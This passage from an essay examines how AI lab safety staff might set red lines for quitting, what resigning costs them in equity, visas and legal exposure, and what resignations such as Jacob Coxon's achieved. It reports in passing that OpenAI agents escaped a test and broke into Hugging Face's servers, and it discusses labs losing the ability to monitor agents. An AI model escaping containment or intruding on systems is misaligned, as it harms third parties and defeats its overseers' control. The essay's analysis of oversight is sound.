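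A reader asked Carlsmith why he was accepting shares at all, since someone who helps to shape and assess Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that training should stop. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He weighed it against the good he could do with donations, as well as security, family and the freedom to fund his own work, and acknowledged that some of these reasons are not altruistic. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider if his role or the situation changes.

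Another Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that they hardly affect his decisions. He said he couldn't recall ever thinking about his own holding when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Someone pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. He conceded this, but thought his colleagues, his secure high-status job and the pleasure of being on the inside biased him far more than the money did.

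A safety employee's shares may have little influence on the arguments he has at work. If he owns $3 million of shares and wins an argument that lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, he loses $30,000, and only on paper. But if he resigns with $1 million unvested, he loses all of it at once. His record of arguing for decisions that cost the company money is therefore poor evidence of how he would behave when a red line required him to leave.

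Carlsmith also raised the idea of paying safety staff in cash, with the same total value as other employees' pay. This would remove most of the cost in the table, since an employee who left after 30 months would keep all her pay for those months. But if the cash were worth less than other employees' pay, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable.

### What a donation pledge does

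About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. One employee said that relatively early staff get three matching shares for each one they pledge, on up to half of their holding, and later staff get one for one on up to a quarter.

A pledge reduces what an employee personally loses by leaving, but it can greatly increase the total loss. Suppose the woman who leaves after 30 months with 1,800 unvested shares had pledged half of them, with a three-for-one match that applies only to shares that vest. She gives up 900 shares of her own, worth $270,000, and the charities lose 3,600 shares, worth $1.08 million. The total loss is $1.35 million, compared with $540,000 without the pledge. If she cares about those charities as much as she says she does, she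 has a stronger reason to stay than a colleague who planned to spend the money on himself. Hatfield-Dodds's rule about pay and pledged donations is meant to address this problem.

Employees who pledge shares may also gain influence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, explains that a special class of employee shares carries votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what each employee has pledged. That gives staff another reason to pledge, and perhaps to stay.

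Giving away vested shares avoids the problem, because the gift stands even if the donor later resigns. Some OpenAI employees who reached the $30 million limit in 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that permanently commit the money to charity.

### The agreement at the exit

The table assumes that employees who leave keep their vested equity. At OpenAI in 2024, that was in doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, resigned that April. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred them from criticising the company for life, and a confidentiality clause covering the agreement itself. Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up his vested equity, which he put at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth and press reports valued at about $1.7 million.

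The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox that May. At the time, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, a claim on the company's future profits. The company's documents gave it the power to cancel vested units and to keep their holders out of share sales. Being kept out of sales mattered almost as much as cancellation, because a former employee who can't join a share sale has nobody to sell to. Piper also reported that the company gave some people seven days to sign and warned that refusing could affect their equity.

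For the employee in the example, a clause like this would raise the cost of leaving after 30 months and speaking freely from $540,000 to the full $1.44 million. It would also keep her from knowing whether colleagues who left quietly had nothing to complain about or had signed.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents containing the relevant powers. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested units and released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that earlier OpenAI agreements had also required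 staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

The episode is good evidence that one person's refusal can change a policy if the refusal becomes public, but weaker evidence that other employees would refuse. Kokotajlo was unusual in being willing to lose the money, and most of the people who had already signed kept silent until OpenAI released them.

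The labs' positions now differ. OpenAI treats vested equity as the employee's own, published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and replaced the profit units with ordinary stock units in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). It still decides who may take part in a share sale. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to disclose that. It later promised not to use the clauses against people who raise safety concerns. That promise is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can amend, so anyone whose quitting condition depends on it should keep a dated copy.

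Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law, and Turner was evidently free to publish a long criticism after he left. But non-compete agreements can hold back staff in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used them there to keep some people from joining a rival for up to a year, on full pay. California does not enforce such agreements. A year on full pay is not a great hardship for someone who leaves in protest, but the delay weakens a threat to join a competitor.

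An employee can ask to see the standard exit agreement before she accepts a job, when she has little to lose by asking. She can also state in her quitting condition that she won't sign anything that stops her from explaining why she left, even for severance pay.

### Sixty days to find a sponsor

Many AI researchers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie skilled workers to a sponsoring employer. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. The share who depend on a visa is smaller, because some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

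An employee on a work visa who keeps a commitment to quit may have to leave the country with her family, even if her children are at school there. An H-1B worker who resigns or is dismissed normally has up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay runs out if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. DeepMind's sponsored staff in London face a similar limit, since the British government normally cuts a worker's permission to stay to 60 days after learning that the job has ended.

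Resigning has one advantage over being fired, which is that the employee chooses the date. Under Priya's condition, a breach on 3 June meant giving notice by 2 August. With two weeks' notice, her job would end on 16 August and her 60-day grace period would last until mid-October, more than four months after the breach. She can use that time better if she sets a yellow line at which she starts looking for a sponsor.

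The proposer of the joint resignation agreement suggested that non-profits could promise to hire people who quit, because the annual limit on new H-1B visas doesn't apply to them. The exemption covers only universities, non-profits affiliated with them, and non-profit or government research organisations, so an advocacy group wouldn't qualify unless research was central to its work. The exemption matters less to someone who already has an H-1B at a lab, because the government has normally counted her against the limit already, and an ordinary company can hire her without entering her in the annual lottery again. It is most useful to people who work at a lab on a student permit or another kind of visa.

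The job must also be real, meaning that the employer needs the work done, pays at least the going wage and supervises it. A charity can't just keep thirty protesters on its payroll while they look for other jobs. The proposer also worried that an organisation set up in advance to hire people who resign might attract official attention, and that a mass resignation could bankrupt it. Thirty salaries of $150,000 would cost $4.5 million a year. A non-profit could more safely promise two or three posts, with job descriptions already written, and pay for an immigration lawyer for everyone else.

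### Never finding out

Some employees will never have to decide whether to quit, because they won't hear that the company has crossed their line. Google's staff learned about the Pentagon contract mostly from the press. Labs also restrict access to information to protect it from spies and competitors. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited some projects to staff with specific clearance, who could not discuss them in shared offices with colleagues who lacked it. This is a reasonable precaution against theft, but it can also keep safety researchers from knowing what other teams have trained.

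The commitment is hardest to carry out when a company uses a model only internally. A public release has a date, a web page and customers, but a model that spends three months writing code for the company's own researchers may leave nothing that outsiders can see. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state doesn't have to publish them, so an employee on another team may never read one.

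This lowers $q$, the chance that she would notice a crossing and leave. If she has a 40 per cent chance of finding out about a crossing and a 60 per cent chance of leaving once she knows, $q$ is only 24 per cent, and outsiders learn very little from the fact that she has stayed.

To improve her chances of finding out, she might ask the head of safety testing in writing every three months whether the company is using any model internally that hasn't been through the tests its policy requires. Her condition can say that a refusal, or no answer within two weeks, counts as a yellow line. A witness can then check whether and when the line was crossed, even if the company never replies. The company may have a legitimate reason not to answer, so a refusal shouldn't be a red line.

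Anthropic's new trading rules may help a little. An adviser to its employees told Business Insider that executives can discuss sensitive information with staff more freely when staff can't trade on it at short notice. This applies mainly to information that would move the share price, which could include a failed safety test at a listed AI company.

### Confidentiality and the law

An employee who has promised to speak out has to distinguish between non-disparagement and confidentiality. Non-disparagement forbids criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts. Confidentiality forbids revealing the company's secrets and usually continues after she leaves. In 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from non-disparagement but not from confidentiality. If the dates are public, an employee can say she resigned because the company released a model before publishing its risk report without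 revealing any secrets. Saying she resigned because the model failed its biology test in March may well breach her contract, and the company could sue her.

Whistleblower laws override confidentiality in some circumstances. They depend on what she reports and on who receives it.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it covers | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
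| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower section of its own; general state labour law covers illegal acts and substantial dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill before Congress | Breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers from AI | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |
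| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of EU law | The company's own channel or an authority; the public under strict conditions |

SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training software may not. She can still rely on California's general labour code, which protects any employee who tells the authorities or a manager about something she reasonably believes breaks the law. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports and send anyone who makes one a monthly update on what they are doing about it.

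An employee whose red line is a broken promise may find that her company has broken no law. SB 53 forbids a large developer to breach its safety framework but lets it amend the framework openly. She can therefore report the company for skipping a test that the framework requires, but if the company openly removes the test from the framework first, skipping it is no longer illegal. The Act protects her for sending the internal debate about the removal to the Attorney General only if she reasonably believes that the change creates a specific and substantial danger. If her chief executive promises at a staff meeting never to sell to the military and later does so, she has nothing illegal to report.

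SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even when the conduct behind it is lawful, but a general loss of trust in the leadership doesn't qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

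Since Anthropic listed, federal law has also protected its employees when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If a company falsely told investors that it tested every model before release, that could be a securities issue as well as a safety one. OpenAI's staff won't have this protection until their company lists, though they can already report suspected securities fraud to the SEC.

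None of the American provisions in the table protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, and none lists an outside safety organisation among the permitted recipients. OpenAI alleged this kind of contact when it dismissed three researchers in October. The European directive protects a person who goes public if she reported the breach first and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. It will probably do little for someone whose employer and contract are Californian. DeepMind's London staff come under a 1998 British law, which covers dangers to health and safety even when nobody has broken a law, but sets extra conditions for disclosures to the press.

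The laws also fit poorly with a plan to quit, because they protect people against retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. An employee who resigns voluntarily has usually suffered no retaliation, so she has no claim for the shares she gave up. If her red line concerns something reportable, she may do better to report it while still employed and make her resignation depend on the response. This also gives the company a chance to fix the problem.

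### Advice for insiders

Very few researchers can judge all this alone, and a friend like Priya can't do it for them. Several services help people who are unsure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, runs one called Third Opinion, which lets an insider anonymously put a question to independent experts. The insider describes the issue without confidential details, and the service finds people who can say whether it is as serious as she fears. This suits a soft line, where she needs a judgement from someone with no financial stake in the answer.

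Psst, another non-profit, offers an encrypted store where workers can deposit accounts of what they have seen. Its lawyers look for matching deposits, so people at the same company can learn that they share a concern before any of them takes a risk. Whistleblower Aid, an American legal charity, represents people who want to report to the authorities, and the British charity Protect runs a free advice line.

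A safety employee should normally talk to a lawyer before she consults anyone else. American trade secrets law allows her to disclose a secret in confidence to her attorney for the purpose of reporting a suspected breach of the law, but no such rule covers a conversation with a sympathetic researcher at another organisation. She should use her own phone and computer for these conversations, because her employer can usually read what is on company devices. She should also leave the company's documents where they are until the lawyer has told her which, if any, she may take, since copying files can give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her, whatever they contain.

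## What does leaving or speaking out achieve?

By the time an employee resigns over a red line, the company has crossed it, so her threat to quit has already failed. Leaving ends her part in the work, which may be reason enough for her, but the company can usually hire someone else to do it. Any further effect depends on what other people learn from her departure and how they respond.

She also has alternatives to leaving. The table compares four actions open to someone whose line the company has crossed.

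| Action | Who learns her reason | What she keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | Her managers, at most | Vested shares and good references | Outsiders can't tell her departure from a better offer |
| Leave and explain | Anyone | Vested shares and the freedom to campaign | She loses access and still can't reveal secrets |
| Stay and object in public | Anyone | Her job, her access and the shares still to vest | People may doubt that she means it, and the company may stop her |
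| Stay and report through official channels | A manager or an authority | Her job, her access and some legal protection | She needs a breach or a specific danger, and the public may hear nothing |

Quitting without explanation withholds information from colleagues as well as outsiders. If ten people quit over the same decision and none of them explains why, each may think she was the only one who objected. An official report can contain evidence that an employee couldn't lawfully publish, but its effect depends on someone in authority acting on it.

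A safety employee can complain to her managers, then object in public and then resign. The order matters because once she has resigned, she can't raise the matter at a staff meeting.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. That July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon took his worries to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview. He decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". Daniel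 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, told him that quitting was right.

On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

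The end of his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, was more hopeful. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. But he thought avoiding a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he didn't feel the world was on course for that. Having left himself, he closed by asking researchers at the labs whether they would keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

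Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. He had found its safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the same Wall Street Journal interview. He objected that no company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. None of the event-based lines on Hatfield-Dodds's list would have covered this objection, and an authority would probably have found nothing specific enough to investigate.

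Accounts of his departure mention no condition he set in advance. They describe worries that built up as models became more capable and harder to monitor. He had joined the industry thinking that governments could step in during development if needed. He could have turned that expectation into a red line with a date, such as leaving if no government had the power to halt a dangerous training run by the end of 2025. That date would have passed a few months before he changed labs. He might have extended the deadline, but he would have had to give somebody a reason.

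### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff receive their first shares after six. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Leaving without shares makes it harder to accuse him of talking about extinction to make AI products sound powerful, a motive skeptics often suspect in people at AI companies. Axios contrasted him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares vested.

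The sacrifice was smaller than it first appeared, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. On 9 November, at Stanford University, he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people mocked him online and that a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. He may well have meant the promise, but it would have done more for his credibility if he had made it in September. Anyone who plans to explain a resignation in public would do well to decide beforehand what to do with any shares they keep, and to record the decision with their red line.

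### What the post changed

The thread had almost 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), and more than 115 million by the time Axios published its interview. Huamani (2026) wrote in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, since one person can account for several views and many who saw the post will have scrolled past it.

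Two senior colleagues agreed with him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

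Politicians responded within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation, which a decade of hearings hadn't done. That causal claim is doubtful, because Cruz and Sanders were already working on separate bills. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill he already had, which suggests that one more warning adds little for a legislator who is already convinced.

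Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, write that public attention surged after the post and rose further when the chief executives spoke. They don't claim that the post made the chief executives speak.

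The attack on Hugging Face contributed to Coxon's resignation, according to KJZZ, and also alarmed the companies and the legislators. It could therefore have led to both the resignation in September and executives' calls for a slowdown that month, even if neither affected the other. The table separates what was already under way from what the post may have added.

| After 8 September | Already under way | What the post probably added |
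|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Marks state their fears | Both worked on safety; the July break-ins were public | The occasion, since both were replying to him |
| Legislators call for action | Cruz, Sanders and Lieu had bills in progress | Publicity, and perhaps urgency |
| Chief executives back a slower pace | More than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July statement on pacing; both companies had paused some training; Amodei had called for a slowdown before | Possibly the timing |
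| The New York City Council hears Coxon on 5 October | The council was weighing a package of AI bills | A witness from inside two labs |
| Anthropic lists its shares in November | It had filed confidentially in June | No visible effect |

Jacob Coxon's testimony at a New York City Council hearing is the clearest practical gain from his leaving Anthropic. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and had asked for him in particular. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified the same day. *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (news.at, 2026) reported that Coxon told the council the companies were being extremely reckless and that nobody knew how to stop models from developing goals of their own. A current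 employee of one of the companies could hardly have contradicted its executives so freely.

His main demand was that Anthropic refuse to let models build their own successors, which he accused it of planning to start as early as the following year. The demand had made little progress by 19 November, when he joined protesters outside the company's headquarters on its first day of trading. He had concluded that only political action would slow the companies down. He would still have liked to do safety research, but thought there was too little time left for it to help.

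### One general letter and one specific essay

Two resignations in February 2026 had drawn a much smaller response. One was by Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and went on to write poetry. He posted his letter to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but named no decision that had made him leave, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

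Two days after Sharma's last day, the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, particularly "a potential for manipulating users" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy fifteen days after Sharma left. Readers of his letter couldn't tell whether he had expected this, objected to something else, or wanted a different life. Confidentiality may have kept him from saying more, but the letter raised no specific concern that the company could answer or his colleagues could ask about. Hitzig's readers, by contrast, could look at the advertisements when they appeared and judge whether she had been right.

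A specific reason doesn't make a company more likely to give way. OpenAI has not publicly tied any change in its advertising to Hitzig's departure, and advertising could be worth a great deal to the company. Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest effect on policy, leading OpenAI to release former staff from non-disparagement terms. The dispute concerned one document, the terms were embarrassing to defend, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them, so $B$ in the earlier model was small. Coxon was asking a whole industry to give up something worth far more.

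Neither Sharma nor Hitzig is known to have set a condition in advance. Hitzig's essay comes closest to the explanation someone would give after acting on such a condition, because it links her departure to one decision that other people could observe. If she had told her managers a year earlier that she would leave over manipulative advertising, they could at least have considered it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

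Safety staff who object from inside can also be fired before they choose to quit. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

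By their own account, the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had acted as cautious advice would recommend. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their statement that they had dealt with outside organisations in discussion with board members and senior executives. According to their letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

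OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes their full statement. OpenAI may be right, and employers often keep such matters private. Either way, remaining staff who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations with outside researchers are safe.

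The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and protect open discussion between its researchers and independent ones. OpenAI replied within about a day. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it had already promised in September, and agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". That wording commits OpenAI to less than the letter asked for, because it could abandon the aim if its rivals did. Still, the reply is public and dated, so an employee who stays could use it to set a condition for acting, such as OpenAI having no outside assessor in place by a certain month.

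The dismissals also reached Congress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. The letter was not legally binding, so Altman could decline.

### Who is left inside?

People who argue against resigning worry most about who will be left at the lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are seriously worried about catastrophe. Twenty of those 100 resign, and the lab fills their posts from a pool in which one applicant in twenty shares their concern, so it gains one worried researcher. The lab still has 1,000 researchers and does about as much work as before, but 81 of them are now worried instead of 100.

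In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. The eight included both leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI then closed the team. Of the ten researchers and policy staff who contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for that work, only three were still at the company five months later.

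It is less clear that the departures caused the loss of influence. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities. He also said his team had been "struggling for compute", though OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. If his account is right, OpenAI was already ignoring the team's advice before its members left, and their staying would have changed less than the numbers suggest.

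Events in the summer of 2026 better support the case for staying. Balesni and Korbak worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the public learned from METR's report how large the incident was. If everyone who shared Balesni and Korbak's concerns had resigned a year earlier, OpenAI might have had fewer employees pressing for an outside investigation. Coxon cited the attack in his thread as a warning that had made agreement between the labs more feasible, so some of what made his resignation persuasive came from people who had stayed at a rival company.

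Those who favour leaving reply that people who quit can put the same effort into campaigning, research or advising a legislature, which the objection leaves out. Their usual example is Kokotajlo, who they say did more good by leaving than he could have done by staying. They also argue that safety researchers who stay lend the company credibility even when they have little power, and that outsiders can't easily allow for this unless the researchers say how much influence they have.

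The two arguments apply to different people. A lab loses a good deal of oversight when someone who runs safety tests or can delay a launch leaves. Coxon had been training models at Anthropic for four months, so the company lost very little oversight when he left, and the safety staff who agreed with him were still there. A well-known safety researcher with no say in decisions may have the weakest case for staying, because the company benefits from her reputation and she gets little in return.

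A person can also stay and set a red line on the tasks she will do. One OpenAI researcher has described a personal pledge that would rule out directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, but it also helped make chatbots commercially successful. Keeping such a pledge requires much less sacrifice than keeping a promise to resign, and a manager can test it during routine work by assigning a forbidden task.

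### Agreeing in public and staying

Safety researchers had been arguing about the third action in the table for a year or more before Hubinger and Marks took it. In a 2025 forum debate, some people urged lab employees who thought the race should stop to say so openly. They pointed out that officials hear researchers on podcasts sounding cheerful about their latest results and conclude that the situation is under control. They also thought that warning of serious risks was very different from saying that everyone, including one's own employer, should stop, and that officials notice when nobody inside the labs calls for a stop. Even a dozen respected people at one lab calling for it might make it easier for others to do the same, and eventually for a chief executive to.

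A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He argued that Geoffrey Hinton and others had already said the same, and that a few dozen employees out of thousands would add little. Many lab researchers sincerely don't support a ban, so the public would hear a mixed message. He also thought a global ban was politically out of reach, and preferred to use his influence on narrower measures. Companies let staff talk to journalists on the understanding that they will be careful, and anyone who isn't may lose that permission. He was more sympathetic to writing an internal memo. His opponents agreed that for a little-known researcher, a brave memo to colleagues might do more good than a public statement.

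They disagreed about what follows if a company withdraws that permission. One side saw this as normal caution at a large firm. The other thought that a lab that lets its alignment researchers describe their progress but not their alarm is using them to reassure the public, and that leaving and giving this as the reason would then be better than staying. Someone who holds the second view could set quite a firm red line by deciding in advance to resign if the company forbids her to say in public that she thinks the race should stop.

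The response to Coxon's post is some evidence that a handful of insiders can matter. Nolan noted that resignations with dire warnings were not uncommon at AI labs, but that this time people who still worked at Anthropic had confirmed parts of what Coxon said. Critics could not dismiss Hubinger and Marks as bitter former employees or accuse Coxon of protecting his job. But Hubinger and Marks were replying to a post that tens of millions of people had already seen, and a similar statement on a quiet day might have gone unnoticed.

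They also spoke at the lab where it was probably safest to do so. One Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable wrote in the 2025 debate that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the current course. The researcher often said such things inside the company without much social penalty, but didn't expect that to be true elsewhere. At OpenAI, the three dismissals will have made staff more cautious, whatever the real reason for them. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

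Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, makes the broader case for objecting from inside in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that companies give way because many of their people want to do right and because executives fear losing talent if staff decide they are "the bad guys". One of his examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order halting the training of a dangerous model, only one court could grant it, and each order would lapse after 45 days. States would have lost most of their AI safety laws. After heavy public criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about states. By Wiblin's account, the rewrite would let states set standards for evaluators but not stop a training run. The company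 conceded the easier point but not the one Wiblin cared about most. Because the criticism was largely external, it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

Hubinger's statement raises the question of why someone who believes this would go on building the technology. Coxon anticipated the question in the thread and answered that Anthropic's staff expect others to build it less responsibly. Some readers will accept that, and others will conclude that a person who stays can't really believe in a 10 per cent chance of extinction. An employee who speaks out and stays can make herself easier to believe by saying what would make her leave. She could say, "I think the risk is above 10 per cent, and I will leave if the company lets its models train their successors without an outside check." The public would then know what she fears, and her managers would have a reason to arrange the check.
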